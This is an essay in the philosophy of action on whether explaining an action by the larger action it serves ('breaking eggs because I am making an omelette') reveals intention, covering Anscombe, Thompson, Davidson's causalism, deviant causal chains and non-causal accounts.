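# Explaining an action by the larger action it serves, and whether this shows intention

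## Asking why someone is doing something

People often explain one thing they are doing by naming another. A man asks his sister why she is breaking eggs, and she replies that she is making an omelette. Normally that satisfies him, though she has only named a larger action that the egg-breaking is part of, without mentioning any wish, belief or plan. Philosophers of action have argued for almost seventy years about what he learns from an answer like hers. Elizabeth Anscombe, and after her Michael Thompson and Candace Vogler, hold that explanations of this form are basic to acting intentionally at all. Most of their colleagues think the answer works only because unmentioned desires, beliefs and intentions cause her to move as she does. The disagreement matters in practice because an explanation like hers seems to reveal an intention, and we would like to know when we may credit a person with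 one, let alone an animal, an infant or an AI system.

Anscombe (1919–2001) taught at Oxford and Cambridge and was a close friend of Ludwig Wittgenstein. In his Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), Thompson calls her *Intention* (1957) the founding document of contemporary philosophy of action. She wrote it in the years when she was fighting Oxford's decision to give Harry Truman an honorary degree, and Rachael Wiseman argues that the book is a product of those ethical and political quarrels. Anscombe's pamphlet against the degree, excerpted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention*, shows the connection. She writes that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends is always murder, but that someone who attacks munitions factories as carefully as he can does not commit murder merely because he knows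 that some innocent people will die. Whether a killing is murder can therefore depend on what the person is doing as a means to what, so we need a way of finding that out.

### Three uses of "intention"

We speak of intention in three ways. A writer may intend to finish an article by the end of the month before he has typed a word of it, which is usually called intention for the future. He may be typing with the further intention of producing an opening sentence, which is called the intention with which someone acts. And he may be typing these words intentionally, rather than leaning on the keyboard, which is called intentional action. These examples are roughly those of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009).

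Anscombe thought it implausible that the word "intention" simply has three meanings, in the way that "bank" has two, so something must connect its uses. Many philosophers pick one use as basic and explain the other two by it, but the record of these attempts is discouraging. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, recalls that in 1963 he took acting with an intention to be the basic notion and expected intending to be simple to explain afterwards. When he finally worked on intending, he found it the hardest of the three and came to think the other two depended on it.

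Anscombe proceeds differently, though her readers vary somewhat in how they describe her procedure. Thompson has her taking intentional action as prior. Holton, in *Anscombe II*, a set of lecture notes, contrasts her with everyone who makes one use basic, and stresses that she keeps moving between all three. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, suggests that she is only choosing an order of investigation, which would make both descriptions fair. She finds that the uses largely coincide. If someone asks me why I am going upstairs, I can answer "I am going to fetch my camera", "I am fetching my camera" or "in order to fetch my camera", and it makes no difference which I choose. The first answer is about the future, the second names an action under way and the third gives a purpose. Anscombe says that the three are equivalent "to a certain extent", and the qualification matters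 because a person can also form an intention and then do nothing about it.

Anscombe begins with intention for the future, which looks like the purest case, but gets stuck on how stating an intention differs from making a prediction. If a student says "I am going to fail this exam," the grammar doesn't show which she is doing. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, points out that her justification might. If she justifies the remark by saying that she has failed every other exam in the course, she was making a prediction. If she says that she wants to annoy her parents, she was stating an intention. The first reply gives evidence that she will fail and the second gives a reason for failing, so it seems that we need to understand reasons for acting before we can get further with intentions.

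### Which "Why?"

Anscombe says that intentional actions are those to which "a certain sense of the question 'Why?'" applies, the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach strikingly social. It is social in that it distinguishes intentional action by a question one person can ask another.

It also threatens to be circular. If we explain the right sense of "Why?" by reasons for acting, we still have to explain what a reason for acting is, and Anscombe admits that these are the same problem. Speaks distinguishes the senses with everyday cases. Someone tells you that the cafeteria is serving french fries, you ask why (meaning why he thinks so), and he says he read it on the sign. The lights go out, you ask why, and the answer is a blown fuse. A man leaves a lecture, you ask why, and the answer is that he needed more coffee.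 Only the last answer gives a person's reason for doing something.

Coming first in time doesn't distinguish causes from reasons, because a reason can also mention something in the past. If a man is asked "Why did you knock the cup off the table?" and answers "I thought I saw a face at the window and it made me jump", he is giving a cause. A man who says that he killed someone because "he killed my father" also mentions something in the past, but he is surely giving a reason. Anscombe suggests that the avenger's answer involves ideas of good and harm, while the startled man's does not. She doesn't claim that the line is always sharp, and "I put it down because he told me to" could fall on either side.

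So she instead collects the answers that reject the question. The plainest is "I was not aware I was doing that." A man who did not know that his saw was squeaking cannot have had a reason for making it squeak. The answer might be a lie, and sometimes it is hard to make sense of. If a man sawing a plank says he didn't know he was sawing a plank, you have to work out what he could mean, perhaps that he doesn't know the word "plank".

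The question also does not apply when the person knows what is happening only by observing it, as he might know of the movements of his own gut. Nor does it apply to the jerk people sometimes give as they fall asleep. They feel the jerk without having to watch themselves, but they would have to investigate to say what caused it. The startled man is a harder case, since he knows without investigating what made him jump. Anscombe calls what made him jump a "mental cause" and excludes this case too.

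Speaks doubts that conditions about what the agent knows can pick out intentional actions. Someone who falls over because he is dizzy may feel both that he is falling and that dizziness is the cause, yet he does not fall intentionally. This is a good objection to a definition that uses only those conditions. It has less force against Anscombe's whole account, in which an answer that merely states a cause is the wrong kind of answer, whatever the person knows. But her account then depends on the distinction between reasons and causes, which she concedes is blurred in places.

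For Anscombe, the question "Why are you doing that?" still applies when the answer is "For no particular reason" or "I was just doodling". She compares it to asking how much money someone has in their pocket, which is a good question even if the answer is none. Idle actions are therefore intentional on her account, though they serve no further purpose. She argues that they could not be the only kind of intentional action. If everyone always replied "For no particular reason", the question would not exist, and there would be no intentional actions for it to pick out.

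### The man at the pump

Anscombe's best-known example is an assassination. A man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house. Someone else has contaminated the source with a slow, cumulative poison that nobody will notice until it is too late to cure. The house belongs to a small group of party chiefs and their families. The chiefs control a great state, are exterminating the Jews, and may be planning a world war. The poisoner has calculated that if the chiefs die, good men will come to power, and he has explained all this to the man at the pump.

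Many descriptions of what the man is doing are true. He is moving his arm up and down and contracting certain muscles. His arm is casting a shadow on a rockery, and from one particular spot the shadow looks like a face. He is making the pump click in a noticeable rhythm. He is also pumping, supplying the house with water, and poisoning the people who live there.

We can ask "Why?" about each of these descriptions. If we ask why he is contracting those muscles or tapping out that rhythm, the answer is that he wasn't aware that he was. But if we ask why he is moving his arm, he can say that he is pumping. He is pumping because he is filling up the household's supply, and he is doing that because he is poisoning the household. Unlike the rest, these four descriptions, from moving his arm to poisoning the household, form a series in which each action is explained by the next.

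Philosophers say that an action is intentional *under a description*. Oedipus struck a man on the road who was, unknown to him, his father. That single blow was intentional under the description "striking a man" but not under the description "striking his father". In Anscombe's example, a man knows that he is sawing a plank but has no idea that it is Smith's, although sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action. So the question "Did he do it intentionally?" is incomplete until we specify a description of what he did. Millgram gives the example of a cook who chops vegetables on a board from which he failed to rinse the soap. The cook is both making a salad and getting soap into it, but he intends only to make the salad.

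The four descriptions at the pump also form an order, which Anscombe calls the A–D order and which matters most for the argument about explanation. Each description after the first gives an intention in the action as previously described, and the last, poisoning, gives the intention of the action under any earlier description. The man moves his arm and pumps in order to poison the household, but he doesn't poison it in order to move his arm. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he worked out what to do by going through the same order backwards, from the deaths he wanted to the water supply and finally to something he could do there and then with his arm.

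Millgram pictures the actions as nested like Russian dolls and sums up the idea as "the why is the what". To ask why the man is moving his arm is to ask what, more broadly, he is doing. The nested actions can happen at the same time. In an example from later in her life, Anscombe puts ink on paper, and with that one movement of the pen she writes, signs her name, joins a petition, takes part in a campaign and keeps a promise. But the agent must see each action as a way of doing the next. If someone says they are going upstairs "to get my camera" while knowing that it is in the basement, nobody can make sense of their answer.

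Suppose the man knows about the poison but doesn't care, and says that he was only doing his job. Anscombe holds that this answer falls outside the range she used to define intentional action, so by her criteria he poisons the household knowingly but not intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says of a very similar man that he poisons them intentionally, although he neither intended nor desired the harm. Ordinary usage probably supports the encyclopedia, and few people would excuse him. But the two views differ less than it seems, because both hold that he is no longer pumping in order to poison the household. He can't make this true just by saying so. Anscombe discusses a man who, when accused of murder, decides that his intention was only to earn his pay, and she finds it absurd that such a decision could settle the matter.

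### Two ways to give a reason

Philosophers call an explanation of an action a *rationalization* when it gives the reason on which the person actually acted. The term is misleading because in everyday English a person rationalizes when, for example, he snaps at a child out of tiredness and afterwards persuades himself that it was for the child's good. That explanation is not a rationalization in the philosophers' sense, since the child's good was not his reason.

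Bianchin's *Intentions and Intentionality* uses a light switch to illustrate two forms of rationalization. If someone asks why you are flipping the switch, you may say "Because I am turning the light on" or "Because I want to turn on the light." The first answer is a *means-end rationalization*, which explains one action (the explained action) by another action that the same person is doing and that the explained action serves (the explaining action). The second is a *psychological rationalization*, which cites what the person wants, intends or believes. Thompson calls the two forms "naive" and "sophisticated". His stock example of the naive form, according to Speaks's *Naive and sophisticated action theories* (2009), is breaking eggs to make an omelette. Thompson does not mean "naive" as a criticism, since he builds his theory on the naive form.

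*Causalism* is the view that a reason explains an action by causing it, usually through a belief and a desire. Its most influential defender is Davidson. A causalist will naturally regard the psychological answer as fuller and the means-end answer as shorthand for it. Anscombe's followers think the means-end answer is complete without the psychological one.

Either answer would lead a listener to say that you intend to turn on the light. This is hardly surprising with the psychological answer, which reports a state of mind. But the means-end answer contains no psychological word, so it is fair to ask what entitles the listener to infer an intention from it. Anscombe would reply that the listener is right to look for the intention in what you are doing. She observes that a list of what a man is doing will mostly contain things he intends, and she thinks the study of intention should start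 with what he physically does, which most people suppose comes last. She also denies that an intention is something extra that accompanies the movements and makes them intentional. If it were, she argues, nothing would tie it to the movements, and chopping vegetables could turn out to be intentional under any description. Millgram finds this argument unconvincing, and he seems to be right. An opponent can say that the extra item is a mental state that directs the movements and therefore fits them closely enough.

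Speaks also objects that even if we find out what people intend by watching what they do, intentions may still be states of mind that lie behind their actions. Physicists find out about electrons from the blips on a measuring device, and nobody concludes that electrons depend on blips. This seems right as an objection to any quick argument about what intentions are, but it doesn't show that actions are bad evidence of intentions. Still, the physicist relies on knowledge of how the device works, and the man in the kitchen may similarly rely on knowledge about his sister, for instance that she has ordinary human wants and beliefs. Is knowing that she is breaking eggs because she is making an omelette enough to entitle him to attribute an intention to her, or must he also take the rest of her psychology for granted?

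## What "I am doing A because I am doing B" says

The man in the kitchen hears his sister say that she is breaking eggs because she is making an omelette. If her answer is true, she is doing both things herself, and the omelette is under way. Breaking the eggs also serves making the omelette, as a phase of it, a part of it or a means to it, and she is breaking them because doing so serves that larger action. If any of these conditions is missing, either her answer is false or she is using "because" in another sense.

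### Testing the conditions

Suppose she also hums while she cooks. Both are her own doing, but the humming does nothing for the omelette. "I'm humming because I'm making an omelette" could still be true, if cooking puts her in a good mood and the mood makes her hum. The cooking would then be the cause of the humming and not its purpose. But if she uses the song as a timer and takes the pan off the heat after three verses, humming is a means of getting the omelette right, and the same sentence gives her reason. So we can't tell whether an action serves the cooking just from the kind of action it is.

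Side effects are harder because they are connected with the larger action. A boy walking to school knows that he is wearing out his shoes, and he might say, "I'm wearing out my shoes because I'm walking to school." That is true, but only because walking causes the wear. The wear doesn't help him get to school. The phrase "in order to" shows the difference. The sister is breaking eggs in order to make an omelette, but the boy isn't wearing out his shoes in order to walk to school. Anscombe relied on the same distinction in her remark about attacks on munitions factories.

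The boy's purposes matter here, not his knowledge, since he can foresee the wear even if it serves no purpose of his. If he hates the shoes and hopes for a new pair, he may take the long way round because he is wearing out his shoes. Wearing them out is then one of his aims, and walking is his means to it.

Now suppose the man in the kitchen is breaking eggs because his sister is making an omelette. This gives his reason, and breaking eggs is a necessary step in making the omelette, which is already under way. But it isn't a means-end rationalization, because that relates two actions of the same agent, and the omelette is his sister's. Without this restriction, we would draw the wrong conclusions about people's intentions. His sister's answer suggests that she intends to make an omelette, but his doesn't suggest that he does, since he may only want to be useful or to eat sooner. He can give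 a means-end rationalization by naming an action of his own, such as "I'm breaking eggs because I'm helping my sister." If they are cooking together, "because we're making an omelette" might also do, if we are willing to treat the pair as one agent.

Controlling what someone else does doesn't make it one's own action. In *How to Perform a Nonbasic Action*, Kelley (2022) imagines a button that makes the person who presses it sneeze, and supposes she could make somebody else sneeze in exactly the same way. Kelley thinks her own sneeze can be an action of hers, but the other person's can't, however precisely she controls it, because she only brings it about. If asked why she is pressing the button, she can answer "I'm making him sneeze", which is something she is doing, unlike his sneezing.

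The larger action must also still be going on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, Vogler thinks of an action as a series of steps towards an end point. The encyclopedia gives the example of making a persimmon and hazelnut salad. The cook chops the nuts, slices three persimmons, adds watercress, and tosses everything with the dressing. If she goes on obsessively chopping nuts after that, the chopping looks the same as before, but she can no longer explain it by saying that she is making the salad, because the salad is finished.

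Finally, the agent must take the step because it serves the larger action. Suppose that the sister, while making an omelette, reaches for the salt and knocks two eggs into the mixing bowl, where they break. The omelette needs broken eggs, but that isn't why she broke them. In one sense she did break them because she was making an omelette, since otherwise they would have been in the fridge. So it isn't enough that the larger action led to the step.

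We also use the same form of words when nobody has a reason for anything. Bianchin points out that a tree may be leaning because it is falling down. The same tree is doing both, the fall is under way, and the leaning is plausibly a phase of it, yet the tree has no reason to lean. Most of what makes the sister's answer a rationalization must therefore come from her "because", and philosophers disagree about how to understand that word.

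### Under way and complete

"John made the omelette" and "John was making the omelette" are both in the past tense but differ in what linguists call aspect. The first is *perfective* and presents the action as complete, while the second is *imperfective* and presents it as under way. Speaks (2009), in *Thompson on aspect and the primacy of naive action explanations*, explains that Thompson uses this contrast to separate descriptions of events from descriptions of states. We can describe an event either way, as in "John walked to school" and "John was walking to school." With states, we lack this choice: there is only one way to say that John was taller than six feet, and "I was believing" is barely grammatical.

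The two aspects have different implications. "I made a salad" implies that at some point there was a salad, but "I was making a salad" does not, because I may have been interrupted by a phone call, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example. In the same way, it can be true that the sister was making an omelette even though she dropped the pan and nobody ate anything.

It is hard to say what makes an imperfective sentence true. An early proposal in formal semantics was that "John is walking" is true at a moment if "John walks" is true at every moment in some stretch of time around it. This seems to work for walking, because someone who is walking has already walked a little way. But it fails for making an omelette, because it implies that nobody could be making an omelette unless an omelette got made. Linguists call this problem the imperfective paradox.

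The paradox affects how much must be true for an explanation like the sister's to be true. Speaks describes a man who says that he is getting a knife because he is making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, but who hasn't yet discovered that there is no jelly. According to an argument that Thompson opposes, this explanation is false because the man isn't making such a sandwich. That seems hasty, because if he has jelly in the garage, or there is a shop next door, it is natural to say that he was making the sandwich and ran into a problem. If he is snowed in and there is no jelly for fifty miles, it is more natural to say that he was only trying to make one. There is no sharp line in ordinary usage between an action that goes wrong and one that never began, so it will sometimes be unclear whether a means-end rationalization is true.

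Thompson's main observation about aspect concerns the explaining clause. "I walked to the corner because I was walking to school" gives my reason for walking to the corner. "I walked to the corner because I walked to school" doesn't seem to, and a listener would look for another reading, perhaps as a remark about the route. We have to test this in the past tense because English has no perfective present. "I walk to school" means I usually do. Someone explaining an action while doing it therefore has to use the imperfective, so the present tense can't show whether the aspect matters.

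In the past tense, it does seem to matter whether an action is presented as completed or under way. We can explain a completed action, such as my walk to the corner, but we can't use one to explain another action. Speaks finds this observation broadly correct. Thompson infers that when we explain one action by another, we place it within something that was still unfolding at the time. He then argues that "want" and "intend" are further ways of presenting an action as under way.

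One reason to expect the asymmetry is that I must have had my reason for walking to the corner while I was walking there. At that time I hadn't walked to school, and might never do so. My having walked to school therefore can't have been my reason. If a bus had hit me at the corner, it would still have been true that I walked that far because I was walking to school.

The observation holds only for means-end rationalizations, though. People often act for reasons that mention completed actions. Anscombe's avenger, for example, acted because of an earlier killing. Zheng (2021) argues in *A New Kind of Action Explanation and The Life of Complex Action* that the agent's own completed actions can also help explain what he is doing. If a passer-by asks a builder why he is laying bricks now, he can reasonably answer, "Because I have already laid the foundation."

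But Zheng says that it is a good answer for someone who already knows that the builder is building a house and wants to know why he is laying bricks at this stage, perhaps because the questioner is learning the trade. A stranger who didn't know about the house would go on to ask why the builder had laid a foundation. The reply explains the order of the builder's steps, but only because he is still building the house. So it doesn't seem to be a counterexample to Thompson, whose claim was about explanations that cite the larger action a step serves.

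### Parts, preparations and causes

So far "serves" has covered any way one action can help another, but Thompson is more specific. In a passage Zheng quotes, Thompson describes the explained action as a "part, phase or 'moment'" of the larger action. For example, laying bricks is part of building a house, and writing the letter "a" is part of writing the word "action".

An action can be part of another in more than one way. The steps of a recipe are different pieces of activity, mostly done one after another, whereas the man at the pump pumps and poisons the household with the same movement of his arm. Hennig's *Complex procedures instantiated by their proper parts* considers whether the steps of a recipe might also be like the pumping. On one account, a part of a complex action is always a different thing from the whole. On the other, each step is also an instance of the whole procedure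 while someone is carrying it out.

The second account sounds less odd once we think about aspect. While the sister is breaking eggs, she is already making an omelette, and breaking them may be all that her making it consists in at that moment. But when she has broken the eggs, she still has not made an omelette. Hennig concludes that we can't deal properly with actions and processes unless we can express this contrast between doing something and having done it.

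Other actions serve a larger one without obviously being part of it. Thompson mentions, in passing, someone who is buying eggs because she is making an omelette, and someone who is putting on his shoes because he is walking to school. These actions are preparations, since buying eggs isn't part of making an omelette, and someone who is still tying his laces hasn't started walking to school.

Buying eggs to make an omelette also raises a problem for the requirement that the larger action be under way. If making an omelette begins in the kitchen, the woman in the shop isn't making one yet, but if it begins in the shop, buying the eggs looks like part of it after all. Speaks reports a possible reply from Thompson, who notes that we can say a man is organizing the peasants while he is taking a nap. The organizing is under way although nothing is happening that advances it, and the nap isn't part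 of it. Perhaps the shopper is likewise making an omelette while doing something that isn't part of making it. The comparison is imperfect because the organizer has presumably already organized a few peasants, whereas the shopper hasn't cooked anything.

But we also use the imperfective for actions that haven't begun, as when someone buys eggs today because she is making an omelette tomorrow. Thompson also counts "I am going to" as mainly expressing aspect, partly because it behaves like the imperfective in the past. If I was going to bake a cake, it doesn't follow that there was ever a cake, whereas if it was once true that I will bake a cake, then at some time I do bake one. "She's buying eggs because she's going to make an omelette" is also a natural explanation, while "because she will make an omelette" is not. So it seems reasonable to let "under way" include larger actions that are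 still only being prepared for.

Anton Ford, another philosopher who works on Thompson's theory, raises a different difficulty, which Kawase (川瀬), in *Michael Thompson's 'Naive Action Theory'*, thinks could be serious. Suppose someone is making an omelette because he is making breakfast, and breakfast will be only the omelette. Making the omelette is how he is making breakfast, rather than a stage of it, so he will finish both at the same moment. Yet he would still say "I made an omelette because I was making breakfast" and not "because I made breakfast". If the explaining clause is imperfective because the whole is unfinished when the part is done, it shouldn't have to be imperfective here.

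Kawase proposes that we carry the imperfective over from cases where there really is a part and a whole. We may not need to suppose this. The cook must have had his reason the whole time he was making the omelette, and throughout that time breakfast was under way but not yet made. This is enough to explain the imperfective, even though the two actions end together. Ford's example still shows that "part" is the wrong word for some ordinary means-end rationalizations.

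One part of an action can also serve another part. In Ford's example, "I am breaking an egg because I am mixing an egg-batter", the cook breaks the egg to prepare for the mixing, and both are steps towards the omelette. Ford thinks this explanation works much like one that cites making the whole omelette. Zheng sees two differences. The cook who is breaking the egg has already made some of the omelette but hasn't mixed anything yet. Making the omelette also unites all her steps, which mixing the batter doesn't do. Both points seem right, but she can still be breaking the egg in order to mix the batter.

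The explanation depends, however, on one step preparing for the other. Ford points out that two actions can be simultaneous parts of the same larger action without either explaining the other. For example, a pianist plays the left-hand and right-hand lines because she is playing a sonata, but she doesn't play one line because she is playing the other.

The last kind of case is the most disputed. Philosophers call an action *basic* if the agent does it without doing anything else as a means to it, as people normally raise their arms. Voting is non-basic, because one votes by doing something else, such as raising an arm or marking a ballot. When someone votes by raising her arm, raising it constitutes her vote, and nothing further has to happen. Kelley calls this a constitutive means and says that nearly everyone thinks the means to a non-basic action are of this kind. Kieran Setiya, whom Kelley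 quotes, states the view explicitly. He could make himself blush by dropping his trousers in public, but he denies that he would be blushing intentionally.

Kelley argues that a means can also cause a non-basic action without constituting it. She calls this a productive means and gives the examples of sneezing by looking up at the sun and laughing by thinking of a funny joke. Her main example is Ananya, who has lost the normal use of her leg after a stroke and moves it with a remote control. Ananya chooses the speed, direction and path of a kick and presses the buttons, and her leg kicks as she planned. She can't adjust the kick after pressing the buttons. Kelley holds that Ananya kicks intentionally, even though pressing the buttons causes the kick and isn't part of it.

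She says this of only some of the things we cause our bodies to do. On her account it is enough that the movement is the agent's own, that the agent intends it throughout, that the agent intentionally does something else as a method of producing it, and that this causes the movement in a normal way. The verb also matters. "Raising one's arm" may just mean doing something that causes one's arm to rise. In that case, someone who raises their arm by remote control is using a constitutive means, because pressing the button is raising the arm. "Kicking" is different, because if I tap my knee with a reflex hammer, the tap causes a kick, but nobody would say that the tap was the kick.

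Someone who sides with Setiya will say that Ananya intentionally causes herself to kick but doesn't intentionally kick. Kelley asks what she lacks that Jonny, who kicks in the usual way, has. It can't be the ability to stop halfway, since we blink and snap our fingers intentionally without being able to stop halfway. A more promising suggestion is that Jonny controls his leg during the kick, while Ananya controls hers only beforehand. But if Ananya has no way of knowing or affecting what happens between the button and her leg, she also lacks that sort of control over causing herself to kick, which Setiya's side wanted to say she does intentionally. People who build a device that sets off a distant bomb can also explode it intentionally, although they can do nothing more after pressing the button.

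These are good replies to the objection about control, but they don't quite remove the feeling that the man with his trousers down isn't blushing intentionally, though he may well meet Kelley's conditions. But whether Kelley or Setiya is right, we can explain why Ananya is pressing the buttons. If Kelley is right, she is pressing them because she is kicking, or is going to kick, and the pressing is not part of the kick. If Setiya is right, she is pressing them because she is making her leg kick, and the pressing is part of that.

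Setiya's description suggests a general way to defend the idea that the explained action is always part of the explaining one. Although buying eggs isn't part of cooking an omelette, it is part of getting an omelette made. But we can do this with any means, since taking a means to something is always part of bringing it about. We would have to know that buying the eggs serves the omelette before we could count it as a part, so calling it a part would no longer explain how it serves the omelette. It seems better to treat the part-whole relation as only one kind of means-end relation, as Zheng does.

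## How such an explanation differs from a causal one

"She broke the eggs because she was making an omelette" and "He broke his nose because he tripped on the rug" both explain one thing a person did by another thing the same person did. But the man didn't break his nose in order to trip, and his tripping wasn't his reason for anything. Speaks (2009), in *Some objections to naive action theory*, concludes from such examples that the "because" in a means-end rationalization isn't simply the "because" we use when one event brings about another.

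The timing also differs. The man tripped before his nose broke, but the sister still has most of the omelette to make when she breaks the eggs. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, points out that a whole action can't cause its own earlier parts unless causes can work backwards in time.

Causalists can accept all this, because they think the cause of the egg-breaking is the sister's wanting an omelette, not her making one. To decide between them and Anscombe's followers, we need to know whether her answer could be true if no desire, belief or intention of hers had caused her to break the eggs.

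### Two reasons, one action

When Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many philosophers were convinced that reasons couldn't cause anything, according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*. A. I. Melden argued that nobody signals a turn intentionally without wanting or intending to signal, so the desire and the action are logically connected, whereas a cause and its effect are supposed to be logically independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* uses sunburn to explain the mistake. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the exposure and the burn are still separate things, and the exposure causes the burn.

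That reply shows only that reasons could be causes. Davidson also argued that they must be, if they are to explain what we do. He held that we explain an action by giving a *primary reason*, a desire for some end and a belief that the action would help to achieve it. In the encyclopedia's example, Larry goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut and believes that he can get one there. But he also wants a cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of his going. If he goes only for the haircut, Davidson says, that is because the desire for a haircut caused him to go and the desire for a soda did not. Philosophers call the task of explaining this difference without appealing to causes *Davidson's challenge*.

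The same problem arises when we explain an action by a larger one. Fritts, in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, imagines buying eggs while she is making omelettes for dinner, planning an Easter egg hunt, and writing a philosophy paper that will need an experiment with eggs. Buying eggs would further all three activities, and she knows it, but she may be buying them only because she is making omelettes. The paper can wait, and she may not be buying anything for the hunt today. So we can't find her reason by listing her activities and checking which ones buying eggs would serve.

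Davidson's argument relies on causation being the best available way to distinguish the reason Larry acted on from the one he merely had, as Fritts's numbered version of the argument makes explicit. The argument fails if someone finds another way to distinguish them.

*Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* contains a different criticism. To explain why Larry acted on one reason rather than the other, a causalist has to add that some reasons motivate more strongly than others, and non-causalists can say that too. Greater strength may well be why Larry went for the haircut rather than for his other reason. But strength alone doesn't explain what it is for him to go for the haircut. Someone can have a strong reason that plays no part in what he does because he isn't thinking about it at the time.

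### The climber who lets go

For Davidson, a desire and belief that cause an action are a reason for it only if they also rationalize it, by showing what the agent saw in acting that way. Asarnow (2021) argues in *Action and Rationalization* that causalists need this second condition. Someone walks to the library to check out a book, and keeps to the sunny side of the street to avoid the ice. Both desires help to cause the same walk, but avoiding ice isn't the reason for walking to the library.

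Causation relates events however we describe them, whereas a reason explains an action under a particular description. For example, someone walking to the library might take the sunny side of the street to avoid ice. The wish to avoid ice makes sense of "walking on the sunny side" but not of "walking to the library", so requiring the desire to rationalize the action correctly counts it as a reason only under the first description.

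Davidson himself showed that the two conditions together are not enough. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. They would have been a primary reason for letting go, and they caused his hand to open, but he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

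The climber also shows that a psychological explanation can be ambiguous. "He loosened his hold because he wanted to be rid of the weight" is true if we mean only what set off the movement, but false if we mean his reason. The means-end version, "He was loosening his hold because he was ridding himself of the weight", is harder to read as a remark about his nervousness.

In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at someone to kill him and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man did fire intentionally, and he wanted the victim dead, but it seems wrong to say that he killed him intentionally. In this case causalists can plausibly require that the death come about roughly as he planned.

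The climber's case has proved more difficult. Alfred Mele suggests that an intention must be the immediate cause of the action, with no attack of nerves in between. Others require the movement to be sensitive to the circumstances. Someone letting go on purpose would open his hand differently if the rope were sticky, and would do something else if he noticed a safety latch at his hip. Harry Frankfurt and Kieran Setiya require the agent's attitudes to guide the movement while it is happening, whereas the climber's desire only sets it off.

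Guidance seems the most promising of these ideas, since it fits what we would look for in deciding whether he let go on purpose. But it is hard to define guidance without saying that the agent adjusts his movements for the sake of an end, which is what the causalist set out to explain. A sufficiently detailed description of feedback and correction might avoid this problem, though according to the encyclopedia, philosophers have not agreed on any solution.

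None of this answers Davidson's challenge, though. Deviant chains show that a desire can cause and rationalize what someone does without being his reason for doing it, but not that something could be his reason without causing what he does. Davidson kept causation in his theory while doubting that anyone could specify the right kind. Huoranszki (2023), in *Intentional Actions and Final Causes*, quotes him writing in 1987 that the concepts of event, cause and intention are "inadequate to account for intentional action".

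### Explaining without causes

One non-causal reply is that the whole explains the part. We understand why the sister is breaking eggs once we see that this is part of making an omelette, without being told what caused it. Eric Wiland, who defends a view like Thompson's, says that a larger action *contextualizes* a smaller one by showing how it fits into a wider pattern in the agent's life. Fritts sympathizes with him but objects that we can also make sense of an action by placing it in a false context. If we say she is buying eggs for the egg hunt, her action makes sense, but we are wrong about why she is doing it.

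Fritts adds that an activity is someone's actual reason only if the action is part of that activity. This rules out the egg hunt as her reason only if buying the eggs isn't part of preparing for the hunt. But the same eggs would do for either. It is hard to see what could make buying them part of making dinner and not part of preparing for the hunt, except that she is buying them for dinner.

Julia Tanney and Giuseppina D'Oro also think that we explain actions by making sense of them. As Capraru describes their view, an action's explanation is whichever reason makes the most sense of it. This would at least let us choose between Larry's two reasons, but we would sometimes choose the wrong one. People put off work and drink too much for short-sighted reasons when they have better reasons to do otherwise. Capraru objects that if the view were right, we would be far more rational than we are.

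Teleological accounts, which explain actions by their ends or purposes, do better. George Wilson and Scott Sehon hold that facts about an agent's purposes don't reduce to facts about causes. In Capraru's example, Amelie could travel to Chicago to meet Carol or to meet Steve, but she goes only to meet Carol. For Wilson and Sehon, meeting Carol is her reason because she is travelling in order to meet Carol, which is a basic fact about what she is doing. Carl Ginet says instead that it is her reason because, while she travels, she intends to meet Carol by travelling. This intention accompanies her journey but needn't cause it. Ginet makes this claim only about free actions and allows that causalism may be true of others.

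Both views give the right verdict about Amelie, and the causalist Capraru thinks that they meet Davidson's challenge. That may be too generous. The challenge is to say what makes it true that she is travelling to meet Carol and not Steve, and Wilson and Sehon come close to just repeating that she is. Sehon says more in work with Guido Löhrer, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Mary eats asparagus, which is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it even if it weren't delicious, but not if it weren't healthy, then she ate it for her health. But Löhrer and Sehon think that these conditionals are true because of her purpose, and they deny that her purpose consists in any causal relation.

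Ginet's answer is more informative, but it is unclear what connects the intention to the journey if the intention doesn't cause or guide anything Amelie does. Suppose she would ignore a message that Carol had moved to Boston, but would change trains at once if she heard that Steve had moved there. Most of us would then doubt that she was travelling to meet Carol, even if she was thinking "I'm going to meet Carol" throughout. Ginet also builds an intention into the explanation from the start, so his account can't help someone who hopes to use such explanations to discover intentions.

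### A place in the reasoning

Fritts thinks that non-causalists have lacked a positive account of how the larger action explains the smaller one, and she finds one in the *practical syllogism*, the usual translation of Aristotle's term for reasoning about what to do. Philosophers disagree about whether the conclusion of this reasoning is a judgment, an intention or an action. Fritts adopts a version from Thompson and Wiland in which it is an action. In this version, the reasoning begins with something the agent is already doing, such as making omelettes for dinner. It adds a fact about means, that cracking eggs is part of making omelettes. The agent concludes by cracking the eggs.

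These three elements form a structure, and Fritts says that we explain the egg-cracking by showing its place in that structure. Philosophers of science already recognize structural explanations. Suppose that two ice-cream sellers end up side by side in the middle of a beach. We can explain this by saying that neither could get more customers by moving. We don't need to know the route each of them took. Their walking there had causes, but Fritts claims that an explanation can leave such causes out.

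This seems a good description of what we learn from an answer like the sister's, which is where the egg-breaking belongs in her practical reasoning. We could learn the same about a cook whose brain worked quite differently. But the shopper's purchase could be the conclusion of three different practical syllogisms, one beginning with dinner, one with the egg hunt and one with the paper. Fritts says that only one of them represents "the structure of her agency", and so has to explain what distinguishes it from the other two.

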